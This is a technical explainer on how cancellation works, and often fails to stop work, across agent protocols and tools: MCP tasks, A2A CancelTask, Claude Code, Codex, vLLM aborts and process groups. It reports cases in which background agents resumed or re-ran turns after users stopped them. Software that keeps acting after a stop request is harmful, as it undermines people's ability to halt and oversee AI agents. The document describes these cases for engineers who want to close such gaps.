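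| Situation | Tasks in 2025-11-25 | Tasks extension |
|---|---|---|
| Tool checks after every 500 records | "Cancelled" at once; writing continues for 10 seconds | Acknowledgment; "working" for 10 seconds, then "cancelled" |
| Tool never checks | "Cancelled" at once and permanently; writing continues for 140 seconds | Acknowledgment; "working" for 140 seconds, then "completed" |
| Job finished just before the request arrived | Error: the task has already ended | Acknowledgment; the next poll shows "completed" |
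| Worker crashes after the request, and nothing updates the record | "Cancelled" | Acknowledgment; "working" until the lifetime runs out |

The older design handled the case in the third row better. It returned an error, so the client knew immediately that the cancellation had come too late, and every interface had a definite answer to display. The new acknowledgment is the same whether the task is running or finished.

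But in the second row that answer is false, and the protocol forbids the server from correcting it, even though clients are meant to rely on terminal statuses. Under the new design, a client can be left waiting for a status that never arrives, as in the last row, but it can at least detect that it has no answer yet. For tools that change data, this is better than receiving a false answer, provided that the client keeps the task ID and continues polling.

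Neither design has a status for work that is still running after a cancellation request. Under the extension, a task's status is "working" both when the server is about to stop and when it has ignored the request. The status message could distinguish the two cases, but it is optional free text.

The extension also still allows a server to report a task as cancelled before the work has stopped. In version 2 of the C# SDK, the built-in task store changes the status to "cancelled" before it signals the tool's cancellation token, so a client can see "cancelled" while the tool is still writing. The tool's final result cannot replace that status, because the store must ignore updates to a task that has ended. To make "cancelled" mean that the tool has stopped, a developer can bypass the store, write the task handlers by hand and change the status only after the tool returns.

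## Cancelling work delegated to another agent through A2A

The agent loop in the example has to cancel the other company's report separately from the record update. Version 1.0 of A2A provides the `CancelTask` operation for this. The client names one task, and the remote agent's server tries to stop it.

Suppose the report has ten sections and the remote agent writes each one with a single 12-second model call. The whole report would take 120 seconds. When the user presses stop at 60 seconds, the agent has written five sections.

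### Getting the task ID in time

`CancelTask` requires the task's ID, which the remote agent's server generates. By default, the `SendMessage` call that delegates the work does not return until the task ends or pauses. A loop that used the default would still be waiting for the reply at 60 seconds, so it would not have the ID it needs to cancel the task. The client can get the ID sooner by setting `returnImmediately` to true, or by calling `SendStreamingMessage`, which sends the task's record, including its ID, at the start of the stream.

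A client without the task ID can still search for the task with `ListTasks`, which returns the tasks that the caller has permission to see. The client can filter them by state, by time of last change or by context ID, which groups the tasks of one conversation. The search is harder if the server chose the context ID, because the client receives it in the same delayed reply as the task ID. MCP no longer has an equivalent of `ListTasks`.

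A remote agent may answer a simple request with a plain message instead of creating a task, so `CancelTask` has no task to cancel.

### What CancelTask sends and returns

Besides the task ID, the request has an optional `tenant` field, which helps route the request, and an optional `metadata` field, which holds free-form keys and values. A client could put its reason for cancelling in `metadata`, but the server isn't required to read it.

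The client must also send the protocol version with every request. The A2A Protocol requires a server to treat a request without a version as coming from a 0.3 client. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 renamed the protocol's methods and task states, so a client that omits the version may get an error instead of a cancellation.

If the request succeeds, the server returns the updated task record, whereas MCP returns only an empty acknowledgment. The record contains the task's state and can include artifacts, which are the agent's outputs so far. If the remote agent published each section as it finished, the client can still retrieve the five drafted sections after cancelling.

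The names of the states in A2A 1.0 messages begin with `TASK_STATE_`, which the table leaves out.

| State | Kind | What it tells a client that has asked to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | Open | The server has the task, but work may not have started |
| `WORKING` | Open | The agent has not stopped yet, or never will |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED`, `AUTH_REQUIRED` | Paused | The agent is waiting for an answer or for authorization; the client can still cancel |
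| `COMPLETED` | Terminal | The work finished before the cancellation took effect |
| `FAILED` | Terminal | An error ended the task, though some servers may also use this state for a cancellation |
| `CANCELED` | Terminal | The server has recorded the cancellation |
| `REJECTED` | Terminal | The agent declined the task |

The ninth state, `UNSPECIFIED`, means the state is unknown. The official Java SDK used to treat an unrecognized state as final, so clients stopped polling when they received one. Version 1.2.0 fixed this, according to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released*.

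A task in a terminal state cannot restart. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* justifies this rule by saying that it lets clients rely on a task's recorded state and outputs. The rule also makes a "canceled" status set too early hard to correct. When a task reaches a terminal state, the server must close every stream for it and refuse new subscriptions. If the agent is still working, the client gets no further updates about that work.

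### Four outcomes of the same request

The exchanges below show how the remote company's server might respond to the user's request to stop. They omit the JSON-RPC envelope and the numeric error codes.

```jsonc
// The request, the same in all four cases
{ "method": "CancelTask", "params": { "id": "report-7f3a" } }

// 1. Canceled
{ "result": { "id": "report-7f3a", "contextId": "ctx-12",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_CANCELED" } } }

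// 2. Still working
{ "result": { "id": "report-7f3a", "contextId": "ctx-12",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING" } } }

// 3. Refused: the agent cannot stop at this stage
{ "error": { "message": "TaskNotCancelableError" } }

// 4. Already finished: the report was complete
{ "error": { "message": "TaskNotCancelableError" } }
```

A server can validly reply "working" to a cancellation request because it only has to attempt the cancellation and return the task's current state. Under the specification, "success is not guaranteed". The client should keep the task ID and poll with `GetTask`, or subscribe to the task's updates, until the task reaches a terminal state.

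The last two replies are identical, although in one case the agent is still drafting and in the other it has finished. The specification lists terminal states as examples of when to return `TaskNotCancelableError`, but it also allows for tasks that do not support cancellation at their current stage. A server may add an explanation to the error, but a client can't count on getting one. It should call `GetTask` after every `TaskNotCancelableError`:

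```jsonc
{ "method": "GetTask", "params": { "id": "report-7f3a" } }

// After a refusal
{ "result": { "id": "report-7f3a", "contextId": "ctx-12",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING" } } }

// After the report was already complete
{ "result": { "id": "report-7f3a", "contextId": "ctx-12",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" } } }
```

An interface that displays "too late to cancel" for every such error would be wrong in the first case, where the agent has 60 seconds of work left.

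`CancelTask` can also fail with `TaskNotFoundError`. The ID may be wrong, the server may have deleted the record of a finished task, or the client may be using the wrong credentials. Credentials can cause this error because A2A Protocol advises servers not to reveal whether a task doesn't exist or the caller just can't access it. The error therefore doesn't show that the work has stopped.

### Repeating a cancellation

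A client that gets no reply to `CancelTask` may send it again. The specification describes the operation as idempotent, meaning that repeated requests have the same effect as one. But it also lists an already canceled task as a reason to return `TaskNotCancelableError`. If the first request worked and only the reply was lost, the second may return this error.

The two rules are consistent if "idempotent" describes the effect on the task and not the reply. HTTP uses the word this way. Deleting a file twice leaves it deleted, even if the second request returns "not found". A2A's rule on duplicates supports this reading, since it allows a second cancellation to return `TaskNotFoundError` once the server has cancelled the task and deleted its record.

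Not all servers return the error, however. Redpanda, a data-streaming company, has a command-line tool that can cancel A2A tasks. According to Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* (2026), if the agent has already finished, the command returns the terminal state unchanged. A retrying client can handle this more easily because it gets the state without a second call. A client that works with agents from several companies has to accept both kinds of reply.

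| Reply to the repeated request | What the client should do |
|---|---|
| A task in state `CANCELED` | Record the state; the agent may still be finishing a step |
| A task in state `WORKING` | Poll until the state is terminal |
| `TaskNotCancelableError` | Call `GetTask` to find out whether the task ended, and how |
| `TaskNotFoundError` | Check the ID and credentials; if both are right, report the outcome as unknown |
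| No reply | Wait and try again, up to a deadline |

Repeating a cancel request also makes sense after a refusal, because the agent may be able to stop later. For example, if the report agent refuses while saving a section, it might accept a second request a few seconds later.

### Closing the stream leaves the task running

Closing an update stream does not cancel an A2A task, because the task's lifecycle is "independent of any individual stream's lifecycle". A task can have several streams, perhaps because two members of a team are watching it, and closing one must not affect the others. By contrast, when a client disconnects from an MCP request over HTTP, the disconnect counts as cancellation.

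If the user's laptop loses Wi-Fi at 30 seconds, the remote agent keeps drafting. The client can reconnect with `SubscribeToTask`, and the new stream starts with the current task record. The agent also keeps drafting if the client disconnects on purpose, and somebody may be paying for every section. A developer who writes one "stop" function that closes all open connections for both protocols would cancel the record update but leave the agent drafting the report.

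In the official Python SDK for A2A, the server used to stop saving a task's events when a client disconnected from the stream, so a client that reconnected did not receive the later ones. Pull request 440 made the server continue processing events in the background after a disconnect, and one of its tests checks that a reconnected client receives the events that follow. The fix brought the SDK into line with the protocol, but it also means that an abandoned agent keeps running until it finishes or somebody cancels it.

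A server's operator may want to stop work for clients that have disconnected. Version 1.2.0 of the Java SDK lets the operator run code whenever a client subscribes or disconnects, and gives that code the task's number of subscribers. The code can also close all of a task's streams, but this does not cancel the task, so the operator would have to add the cancellation. Cancelling as soon as the count reaches zero would be risky, because the client may still be polling or waiting for a push notification, a message that the server sends to a web address when the task changes.

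Software between the client and the agent can make the effect of a disconnect even less clear. KubeMQ sells a message broker with a gateway that relays A2A traffic. When a caller disconnects, the gateway "propagates the cancellation to the agent", according to KubeMQ's *SSE Behavior*. The steps it lists include closing the gateway's connection to the agent, but an agent that follows the A2A rule would not stop because a connection closed. Anyone who depends on this behaviour should test it by disconnecting during a long task and checking whether the agent keeps working.

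### Why the protocol promises so little

A caller can't see inside the remote agent, so A2A standardizes only the agent's description, the task, the messages and the artifacts, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The protocol has no object for a model call, a database write or a process, so it provides no way to report that all of them have stopped.

How an agent stops is therefore up to its developer. In the official Python SDK, the developer writes a class with two main methods, `execute` to do the work and `cancel` to handle requests to stop it, according to A2A Protocol's *The Agent Executor*. An agent that writes reports could stop between sections, while one that books flights might need to finish or reverse a booking first.

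This explains why A2A cannot guarantee that work has halted. It does not explain why A2A lacks a "canceling" state, since such a state would reveal nothing about the agent's tools or plans. MCP's Tasks extension also lacks one.

A client can't look up in advance whether an agent supports cancellation. Each agent's Agent Card declares optional capabilities such as streaming and push notifications, but cancellation is not among those that A2A Protocol tells clients to check there. The practical way to find out is to start a harmless task and try to cancel it before relying on the agent for anything important.

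### Work that the remote agent has passed on

Suppose the report agent has asked a third company's agent to draw the charts. Drawing the charts is then a separate A2A task on a separate server, with the report agent as the client.

The specification's rules for `CancelTask` don't require the report agent to cancel the charts. The operation applies to the specified task, and the rules don't mention work that the task has started elsewhere. A well-written `cancel` method would send its own `CancelTask` to the chart agent, but a server that stops only the report still complies.

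The user's company can't cancel the chart task directly. It may not know that the chart agent exists, and it doesn't have the task's ID. Even with the ID, its request would probably fail, because servers must restrict access to tasks and the chart company dealt only with the report agent.

In two frameworks, a cancellation may not reach a remote agent. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a set of libraries for building agents. In version 1.0.0 of its TypeScript edition, cancelling a run sends a signal to the model request, local subagents and MCP tools, according to Google's *Cancel agent runs*, which does not list remote A2A agents among the recipients. Agno, another framework for building and serving agents, can make a remote agent available through one of its own servers. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* states that remote agents served this way do not support cancellation.

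A company that depends on a remote agent should therefore ask its supplier whether `cancel` also stops delegated work, and put the answer in the contract.

### Cancelling several tasks without a cancel-all operation

The same company may also have delegated many tasks directly. A2A has no operation that cancels them all, and follow-up requests in one conversation can each create a new task that runs in parallel with the others. An operator who wants to stop everything has to do it task by task:

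1. Stop the agent loop, or at least prevent it from delegating more work.
2. Call `ListTasks` on each remote agent's server, with the context ID if only one conversation has to stop. A page contains up to 50 tasks by default and never more than 100, so the client must keep requesting pages until the server returns an empty page token.
3. Send `CancelTask` for every task that is not in a terminal state, including paused ones.
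4. List the tasks again, and repeat until a complete pass finds none that are still open.

The last step is necessary because the server lists the most recently changed tasks first. A task that changes between page requests moves to the front, and the client misses it. The list also contains only tasks that the operator's credentials cover, so if each department has its own credentials, the operator needs all of them.

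### How implementations handle the request

Servers built with the Rust library *a2a-protocol-server 0.3.2* cannot cancel any task unless the developer replaces the default `cancel` method, which returns a "task not cancelable" error. A client could mistake this error for a sign that the task has already finished.

ADK's Python edition had a worse fault in January 2026. Every attempt to cancel a running task failed because the `cancel` method raised `NotImplementedError`, Python's standard error for unimplemented methods. In pull request 4161, ryleymao (2026) proposed a fix that keeps a list of running tasks and cancels the right one with Python's built-in mechanism. A review tool found a race in the first draft that could make the server send two final events if the task finished just before the cancellation. The contributor corrected this and added a test for it.

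The fix sets the state to "failed", with the message "Task was cancelled", where a client would expect "canceled". An agent loop that automatically retries failed tasks might therefore send the report request again and restart the work that the user had just stopped. To avoid this, a client should remember which tasks it has asked to cancel and never retry them.

On 26 January 2026 the pull request was awaiting review by a Google maintainer. ADK's Python edition has since reached version 2.15.1, which Google (2026) released on 25 November. Google's guide to cancelling runs still lists only the TypeScript edition as supported. Google's *a2a extension* describes a newer A2A implementation in the Python edition, which a client selects with `use_legacy=False`. Developers should test cancellation on their installed version, with both values of `use_legacy`, before they rely on it.

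It's also unclear whether cancellation works in TypeScript. Google's *ADK for TypeScript* says the A2A executor's cancel method "should" stop the work and publish a final "canceled" status. The method's only parameter is `_taskId`, and TypeScript programmers often put an underscore before a parameter that a function doesn't use, so the method may do nothing yet.

In Strands Agents, an open-source agent library from Amazon Web Services, the `cancel` method changes the task's state to "canceled" and signals the agent to stop. According to Strands Agents, the agent may still complete its current model call. For the report, the agent could therefore keep running for up to 12 seconds after the task is marked "canceled". If the task has already ended, the method raises an error, in line with the specification.

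Agno's "canceled" status in an A2A reply acknowledges the intent to cancel and "does not prove that an active worker has already stopped". The server can sometimes record a cancellation before the run starts. Agno also has its own cancellation request outside A2A, which returns an empty reply. Agno's *Cancel Agent Run* advises clients to poll the run afterwards for its stored status.

| Server | Reply to a cancellation of running work | What the client should do next |
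|---|---|---|
| Rust library, default method | "Not cancelable" error | Call `GetTask`; expect the work to continue |
| ADK for Python, with the proposed fix | "Failed" | Read the status message; do not retry |
| Strands Agents | "Canceled" | Allow time for the current model call to finish |
| Redpanda | The task's resulting state | Poll if the state is not terminal |
| Agno | "Canceled" | Look for other evidence that the worker has stopped |

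The request format can also differ. Agno's server expects a JSON body containing the task ID, and callers with restricted permissions must add the original session ID. Its automatically generated API description omits the body, so a client built from that description would send an invalid request. For Google's Gemini Enterprise service, Google Cloud's *Method* specifies an empty body and puts the task ID in the URL. It also specifies that if the agent supports cancellation, the client should expect no more updates for the task, so a lack of updates does not prove that the agent has stopped.

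### Cancelling the report

In the example, the user presses stop at 60 seconds, just as the remote agent starts its sixth model call. The result depends on what the client sends and how the remote company wrote its `cancel` method.

| Client and remote agent | What the client sees | When drafting ends |
|---|---|---|
| Client only closes the stream | Nothing | 120 seconds |
| Client cancels; agent has no working `cancel` method | An error | 120 seconds |
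| Client cancels; server changes the state at once, and the agent stops after its current model call | "Canceled" at 60 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Client cancels; server changes the state only when the agent has stopped | "Working", then "canceled" at 72 seconds | 72 seconds |

Twelve seconds of extra drafting may not matter much. The first two rows matter more if the agent emails the finished report to the sales team, because the report would contain figures from the damaged records. After an error, the client should call `GetTask`. If the state is still "working", the user has less than a minute to contact the other company or cut off the agent's access to the customer data. If the client only closed the stream, the user would get no warning.

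If the task does end as "canceled", the charts may still be in progress. The client cannot ask about them within the cancelled task, since a terminal task accepts no more messages. It can start a new task in the same context, refer to the old one by its ID and ask the report agent what it had delegated and whether it cancelled that work. But a language model may write the answer, so it could be wrong. The chart company's task record would be better evidence, but only the report agent's operator is likely to have access to it.

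## Interrupting a coding agent

A coding agent runs many of its tools on the user's machine, so it can often forcibly end a command, whereas an MCP or A2A client can only send a server a request to stop. But Esc, the usual interrupt key, applies to the current turn, and the agent may have other work running outside it.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to correct the 10,000 customer records with a script. The agent writes `fix_records.py` and runs it in a shell, and the script corrects 50 records a second. A test web server is running in the background, and a subagent is writing documentation. The developer has also typed "Then email the sales team", which the agent has not read yet.

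### One keypress at four moments

| When the developer presses Esc | Discarded | Killed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the model is writing the script | The unfinished tool call | The connection to the model service | Work from earlier steps |
| Before the command starts | The request to run it | Nothing | The script on disk |
| 60 seconds into the command | The rest of the job | The shell, and perhaps the script | 3,000 changed records |
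| After the command ends, before the next model call | The next step | Nothing | 10,000 changed records |

The screen may look the same in all four cases, although the number of changed records ranges from none to 10,000.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sema Code*, describe an open-source coding agent that handles interrupts in four phases. These divide the time differently from the table, because all four come after the model has responded:

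1. **After the response arrives.** The agent records a cancellation placeholder for every tool call the model has requested.
2. **Just before a tool starts.** The agent skips the tool and records that it was cancelled.
3. **While a tool is running.** The agent treats a user's refusal, which stays in the conversation permanently, differently from an ordinary stop signal.
4. **After the tools finish.** The agent clears any unfinished results and does not call the model again.

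The second check matters when one response contains several tool calls. If any of them can change something, Sema Code runs the whole batch one call at a time. At most one call is then in progress when an interrupt arrives, and the others have either finished or never started, which makes it easier to work out what changed.

### Generation on the model server

Closing the connection to the model service stops the agent from receiving text, but the server may keep producing it for a while. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, measured the delay in vLLM 0.13.0, an open-source program for running language models. They aborted a request in each of 18 trials, and the receiving program still got a total of 170 tokens of the old responses because those tokens had already entered the queues between the model and the receiver.

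A graphics processor also finishes the step it has started. vLLM processes the prompt in chunks before the model can answer. After an abort, the server took 0.7 seconds to finish a chunk of about 4,000 tokens and 3.9 seconds for one of about 16,000. A new instruction may have to wait until the chunk is finished.

The delays add up when a user interrupts repeatedly. A month of recorded coding-agent use contained 751 aborted turns followed by a new one. The researchers replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes, which had 24 interruptions in three bursts. With ordinary aborts, as many as 22 abandoned generations were running at once, and the server delivered 40,499 unwanted tokens. Only three of the nine final instructions got any output.

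Their alternative, RETIRE, gives each attempt at a piece of work a version number. An interrupt that replaces the work takes effect in five steps:

1. The server makes the new version current and rejects all further output from the old one.
2. It stops launching old work at the next safe point.
3. It identifies which part of the processed prompt the new version can reuse.
4. It starts the new version.
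5. It frees the old version's memory.

The server checks the version again when it delivers each piece of output, which catches tokens that were waiting in a queue. In the same replay, RETIRE delivered no unwanted tokens and produced output for all nine final instructions. In separate tests, it shortened the wait for the new version's first token by a median of 17.1%. The checks slowed ordinary generation by about 1%.

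Under this design, old computation may still be running after it can no longer affect anything. That is good enough for text, where the leftover computation only wastes computing time. It would not be enough for the script, and Zhang and colleagues leave tools and other outside actions to the agent's own software.

These measurements cover one server program and a modified version of it, so they do not show how quickly Anthropic's or OpenAI's services stop. In any case, an agent loop should ignore any output that arrives after an interrupt, because a late token could complete a tool call that the loop would then run.

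### Why an unfinished tool call needs a result

A coding agent sends the model the whole conversation at each step, and some model services reject the conversation if any tool call in it lacks a result. hongo3's *Claude Code Changelog*, a copy of Anthropic's release notes, lists a fix for this problem in the `/branch` command, which copies a conversation. The copies could fail with the error "tool_use ids were found without tool_result blocks".

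An interrupted call may never produce a result, so the agent has to write a placeholder before the conversation can continue. Here are two that it could write for the script, in the format of Anthropic's API:

```jsonc
// Vague
{ "type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_07", "is_error": true,
  "content": "Cancelled by user" }

// Specific
{ "type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_07", "is_error": true,
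  "content": "Interrupted 60 seconds after the command started. The last
    line of fix.log reports 3,000 records corrected. The shell has ended.
    The script may still be running." }
```

The vague version could also describe a command that never started. A model that reads it may rerun the script from the beginning, as if no records had changed. If the script adds a country code to each phone number, the first 3,000 customers' numbers will have the code twice.

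A placeholder result can also be recorded while the tool is still running. Anthropic's Agent SDK lets a developer disable an MCP server that runs inside the developer's own application. According to Anthropic, Claude then receives an error result for each call still running on that server, "without waiting for your handler to return". This behaviour requires Claude Code 2.1.286 or later. The handler, which is the function that carries out the call, may still finish its work after the conversation has recorded an error.

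*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an open-source program of the same name for running agents under a permission policy. The program gives every denied or cancelled call a placeholder result with an instruction for the model not to attempt the denied action by other means. That instruction suits a refusal, but after an interrupt it could mislead the model, since the developer may want it to fix the script and finish the job.

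Agentao also records an end event for every tool call that started. But it passes cancellation tokens only to tools that support them, so for any other tool, a "cancelled" entry in the log is weak evidence that the tool has stopped.

### Ending a shell and the processes it started

Suppose the agent ran the script with this command, which saves the script's output and then shows the last line:

```bash
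python fix_records.py > fix.log; tail -n 1 fix.log
```

The shell starts Python as a child process and waits for it to finish. If the agent sends SIGKILL to the shell alone, the shell ends but Python keeps running, because Linux and macOS do not end a process's children along with it. They give the orphaned process a new parent. Python would then correct the remaining 7,000 records while the agent reported the command as interrupted.

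A process group solves most of this problem because a single signal can reach every process that shares the group's ID. Child processes normally join their parent's group. When someone presses Ctrl+C, the terminal ordinarily signals the whole foreground group. But a coding agent with its own full-screen interface usually reads the keypress itself, so its developers have to write the code that signals the group.

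On Linux, a Python program could do it like this:

```python
p = subprocess.Popen(["bash", "-c", command], start_new_session=True)

# When the user interrupts:
os.killpg(p.pid, signal.SIGTERM)   # ask every process in the group to exit
time.sleep(1.5)                    # give them time to clean up
os.killpg(p.pid, signal.SIGKILL)   # end any that remain
p.wait()                           # collect the shell's exit status
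```

`start_new_session=True` puts the shell in a new process group, so the signals do not reach the agent. SIGTERM comes first so the script can finish the current record and save its count. If the script ignores SIGTERM, it can write up to 75 more records before SIGKILL ends it.

Sending SIGKILL at the end is worthwhile even if the shell exits at once, because one of its children may have ignored SIGTERM.

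Some work escapes the group:

- A process can start a session of its own, as many background servers do. It then belongs to a different group.
- A command such as `docker run` asks a separate service to start a container. The signal reaches the command but not necessarily the container.
- A database may finish a statement that it has already received.

Linux control groups deal with the first case, because a process stays in its control group when it starts a new session. An agent that runs its commands inside a container can likewise stop them all by stopping the container. Neither method can recall a request that has already gone to another machine.

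### Claude Code and its Agent SDK

In Claude Code, Esc stops the current response or tool call, and Claude keeps the work done so far, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. Pressing Ctrl+X Ctrl+K twice within three seconds kills all background subagents.

Work can move to the background without the developer asking for it. The release notes from Anthropic (2026) for October and November describe several ways:

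- The main conversation's subagents always run in the background. This was already so in the terminal, and it has applied to the desktop app and VS Code since 16 October.
- If a background subagent's shell command runs for three minutes, Claude Code moves it to the background. With some model providers this began on 4 November.
- Since 3 November, a message sent to a running background agent moves its current command to the background "without being stopped".
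- Since 6 November, when an MCP server runs a tool call as a task, Claude Code in the terminal moves it to the background right away.

If a background subagent ran the correction script, Claude Code would move the script to the background after it had corrected 9,000 records, and the script would finish 20 seconds later. If the correction were an MCP task, it would be in the background almost from the start. The release notes do not mention whether pressing Esc then sends `tasks/cancel`. Developers can set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_MCP_TASK_BACKGROUND` to make Claude Code wait for MCP tasks inside the tool call.

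Even a foreground tool call can outlast an interruption, as another change from 6 November shows. Developers can attach hooks, which are commands that run at set points, such as after each tool call. The hooks that run after tool calls now also run, for up to 10 seconds, on "tool calls that finish after a new message interrupts the turn".

Exiting Claude Code stops more than pressing Esc does. On exit, it sends background commands a stop request and kills any still running after 1.5 seconds. Before Anthropic introduced this limit on 14 October, some commands could keep running after the user exited from fullscreen mode.

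#### Interrupting from a program

A program that uses the Agent SDK interrupts the agent by calling `interrupt()`. This works only in streaming input mode, where the program can send several messages to one session. The interrupted response ends with a result of type `error_during_execution`, and the session stays open. Anthropic advises Python developers to wait for that result before sending the next message.

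An interrupt does not delete messages that Claude has not read yet. In the example, Claude stops the script, then reads "Then email the sales team" and may send the email even though 3,000 records are already damaged.

Since Claude Code 2.1.205, `interrupt()` has returned a receipt that lists the pending messages. These messages "will still run unless cancelled first", according to HexDocs' *ClaudeAgentSDK.InterruptReceipt*, which documents an Elixir version of the SDK. The list includes messages that have already left the queue for the next turn but that the interrupt cannot reach yet. A program with a stop button should therefore read the receipt and cancel the messages it lists. The SDK's version numbers follow Claude Code's, so in TypeScript the receipt requires SDK 0.3.205 or later.

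The SDK also has two stronger methods. According to Anthropic, `stopTask()` stops one background task by its ID, and `close()` ends the session and forcibly terminates the Claude Code process.

Since version 2.1.203, Claude Code has sent a message whenever its set of background tasks changes, and a program can watch for this message to see which tasks remain after an interrupt. HexDocs' *Runtime Control Features* describes it as the full list of live tasks, so an empty list means that none are left. This is better evidence than the interrupt's own result, but it covers only tasks that Claude Code tracks, which may not include an orphaned Python process.

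#### Files that Claude has already edited

An interrupt leaves edited files as they are. Pressing Esc twice opens a menu from which the developer can restore the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point. The SDK's equivalent for files, `rewindFiles()`, works only if the program has turned on file checkpointing. It can preview the changes before making them.

Rewinding does not undo edits that Claude made through shell commands. Until 22 October, Claude Code treated `sed -i`, which edits a file in place, as an ordinary file edit. Since then it has run the command as written, and `/rewind` no longer undoes the edit. Rewinding would not restore the customer database either, because the script changed it through the shell.

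### Codex

Codex's web app, command-line tool, editor extension and Mac app all use the same agent loop, according to Chen's *Unlocking the Codex harness*. Programs control that loop through the App Server, whose `turn/interrupt` request takes the IDs of a thread (a conversation) and one of its turns. The empty reply only acknowledges the request, and a later message gives the turn's final status.

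A separate request, `thread/backgroundTerminals/clean`, stops every background terminal in the thread. Its reply is also empty. The request is experimental, so the client must opt in when it connects. To end both the turn and the test web server, a stop button needs to send both requests.

Disconnecting is not a substitute for either. According to OpenAI, after a client unsubscribes from a thread, the server keeps the thread loaded until it has had no subscribers and no activity for 30 minutes.

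If the developer only wants to correct the agent, `turn/steer` adds a message to the current turn without stopping it, so any command already running continues. The request must include the ID of the turn it is meant for, which prevents a late correction from being added to the wrong turn. The request fails if no turn is active.

Codex sends clients a combined diff of the turn's file changes, which helps the developer see what an interrupted turn left behind. OpenAI describes `thread/rollback` only as removing turns from the model's context, not as undoing file changes. If the edits stay on disk after a rollback, the model no longer has a record of making them.

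Codex CLI 0.150.0 introduced a hook that runs when a user interrupts a turn. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI v0.150.0* that the hook has one second to finish by default and three at most, and that it never runs for subagents. A developer could use it to end leftover processes, but three seconds leaves little time for a graceful shutdown. According to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*, Claude Code has since added a similar hook that also reports whether a person, another session or the system stopped the turn.

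### Comparing the three agents

"Not stated" in this table means the interrupt's documentation does not cover the point, so developers should test the behavior before relying on it.

| | Claude Code (release notes to 10 November 2026) | Codex (App Server page, no version; hook from CLI 0.150.0) | Sema Code (April 2026 paper, no version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground command | Esc stops it; child processes not stated | Not stated | Receives the stop signal; child processes not stated |
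| Background shells | Esc not stated; `stopTask()` or exiting stops them | Need a separate request | Run under a separate manager; effect of an interrupt not stated |
| Subagents | Background ones have a separate shortcut | Not stated; hook does not run for them | All receive the same stop signal |
| Queued messages | Still reach the model (SDK) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Edited files | Stay; rewinding restores some | Not stated | Not stated |
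| Reply to the program | `error_during_execution`; receipt since 2.1.205 | Empty reply, then "interrupted" | Not stated |

Sema Code has the simplest rule for subagents. Its subagents share nothing with the main agent except the object that carries the stop signal, so one interrupt reaches all of them. Subagents cannot start their own subagents, so there is only one level to stop.

Sema Code's background commands are harder to predict. If a command takes too long, Sema Code hands it to the background manager instead of killing it. When the command finishes, the manager adds a notification to the conversation that prompts the model to examine the result. Wang and colleagues do not explain whether an interrupt prevents this notification. If it doesn't, the agent could start working again several minutes after the developer stopped it.

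### The Agent Client Protocol

Under the Agent Client Protocol, an editor can end an agent's current turn by sending `session/cancel`. The agent then answers the original prompt request with the stop reason "cancelled". The editor can also cancel any single request by its ID with `$/cancel_request`, a newer message that became stable in June (Agent Client Protocol, 2026).

Either side can send `$/cancel_request`, because agents also send requests to editors. For example, if the developer stops the turn while the agent is waiting for approval to run a command, the agent can cancel its approval request so that the editor does not leave the dialog open.

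Support for the message is optional, partly because some single-threaded programs cannot react to it. Under the Agent Client Protocol, a program that does support it must cancel the request's activity and all activities nested inside it. This is stricter than MCP's rule that a server "should" stop. The program must also answer the original request, either with a valid result or with error -32800, "Request Cancelled".

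| Answer to the original request | What the editor learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Partial result | How far the work got, if the agent included that | Whether all processes have ended |
| Complete result | The work probably finished before the cancellation took effect | Whether background work continues |
| Error -32800 | The agent has closed the request as cancelled | How much changed, and whether all processes have ended |
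| Nothing yet | The request is still open | Whether the agent is cleaning up, ignores the message or is stuck |

The editor can stop waiting when the answer arrives. The answer can also include the count of 3,000 records, whereas MCP's cancellation notification gets no reply. The agent may send pending updates before it answers, so receiving them does not mean that the agent ignored the cancellation.

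Error -32800 does not prove that the editor's message caused the cancellation, because a program must send the same error when it cancels a request for another reason, such as a timeout or the model running out of context.

The rule on nested activities is also hard to enforce beyond the agent. If the agent has called an MCP server, it can cancel that call only as MCP allows, and the server may keep working. An agent could do all it can to cancel the work and send -32800 while the record update continues elsewhere.

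### Work that survived or came back

Anthropic's release notes describe several cases in which work in Claude Code continued after someone tried to stop it.

| What happened | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code ignored Esc and Ctrl+C if background agents were running while the main conversation was idle | Fixed in 2.1.49 |
| Background agents started again after a user had stopped them | Fixed in 2.1.191 |
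| Background sessions ran a turn again after a user had cancelled it with Esc | Fixed |
| Background commands could keep running after the user exited from fullscreen mode | Changed on 14 October 2026 |
| A message to a background agent leaves its current command running | Intended behaviour since 3 November 2026 |

In the first case, the keypress did nothing. According to its release notes, Claude Code v2.1.49 fixed this so that pressing either key twice within three seconds killed all background agents. The current documentation gives Ctrl+X Ctrl+K instead, so a developer who learned the older shortcut may press the wrong keys.

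The stop did work at first in the second and third cases. According to the notes for Claude Code v2.1.191, background agents had been "resurrecting" after a user stopped them, and stopping an agent from the tasks panel is now permanent. In the third case, Claude Code restarted a stalled background session, which then repeated the cancelled turn, according to the release notes on GitHub.

In both cases, a process list taken just after the keypress would have shown no leftover processes. Software that restarts failed work must distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop, so the agent should save the cancellation to disk, and the restarting code should check for it before running anything again. Otherwise the correction script could start over from the first record after the developer has begun restoring the data.

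## Stopping a run in an orchestration library

A company that writes its own agent has to decide what happens when a run is stopped, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for Claude Code and Codex. It usually starts from an orchestration library, which supplies the agent loop, runs the tools and saves the agent's state.

Suppose the company in the example built its agent this way, and the record update is now a Python function inside the agent's own program. The function still corrects 50 records a second, and the user still presses stop at 60 seconds, after 3,000 records.

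### Four things a stop button can do

| Choice | What the stop discards | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel now | The unfinished model response, and any tool result that has not come back | Tools that don't react to cancellation; requests that other machines have accepted |
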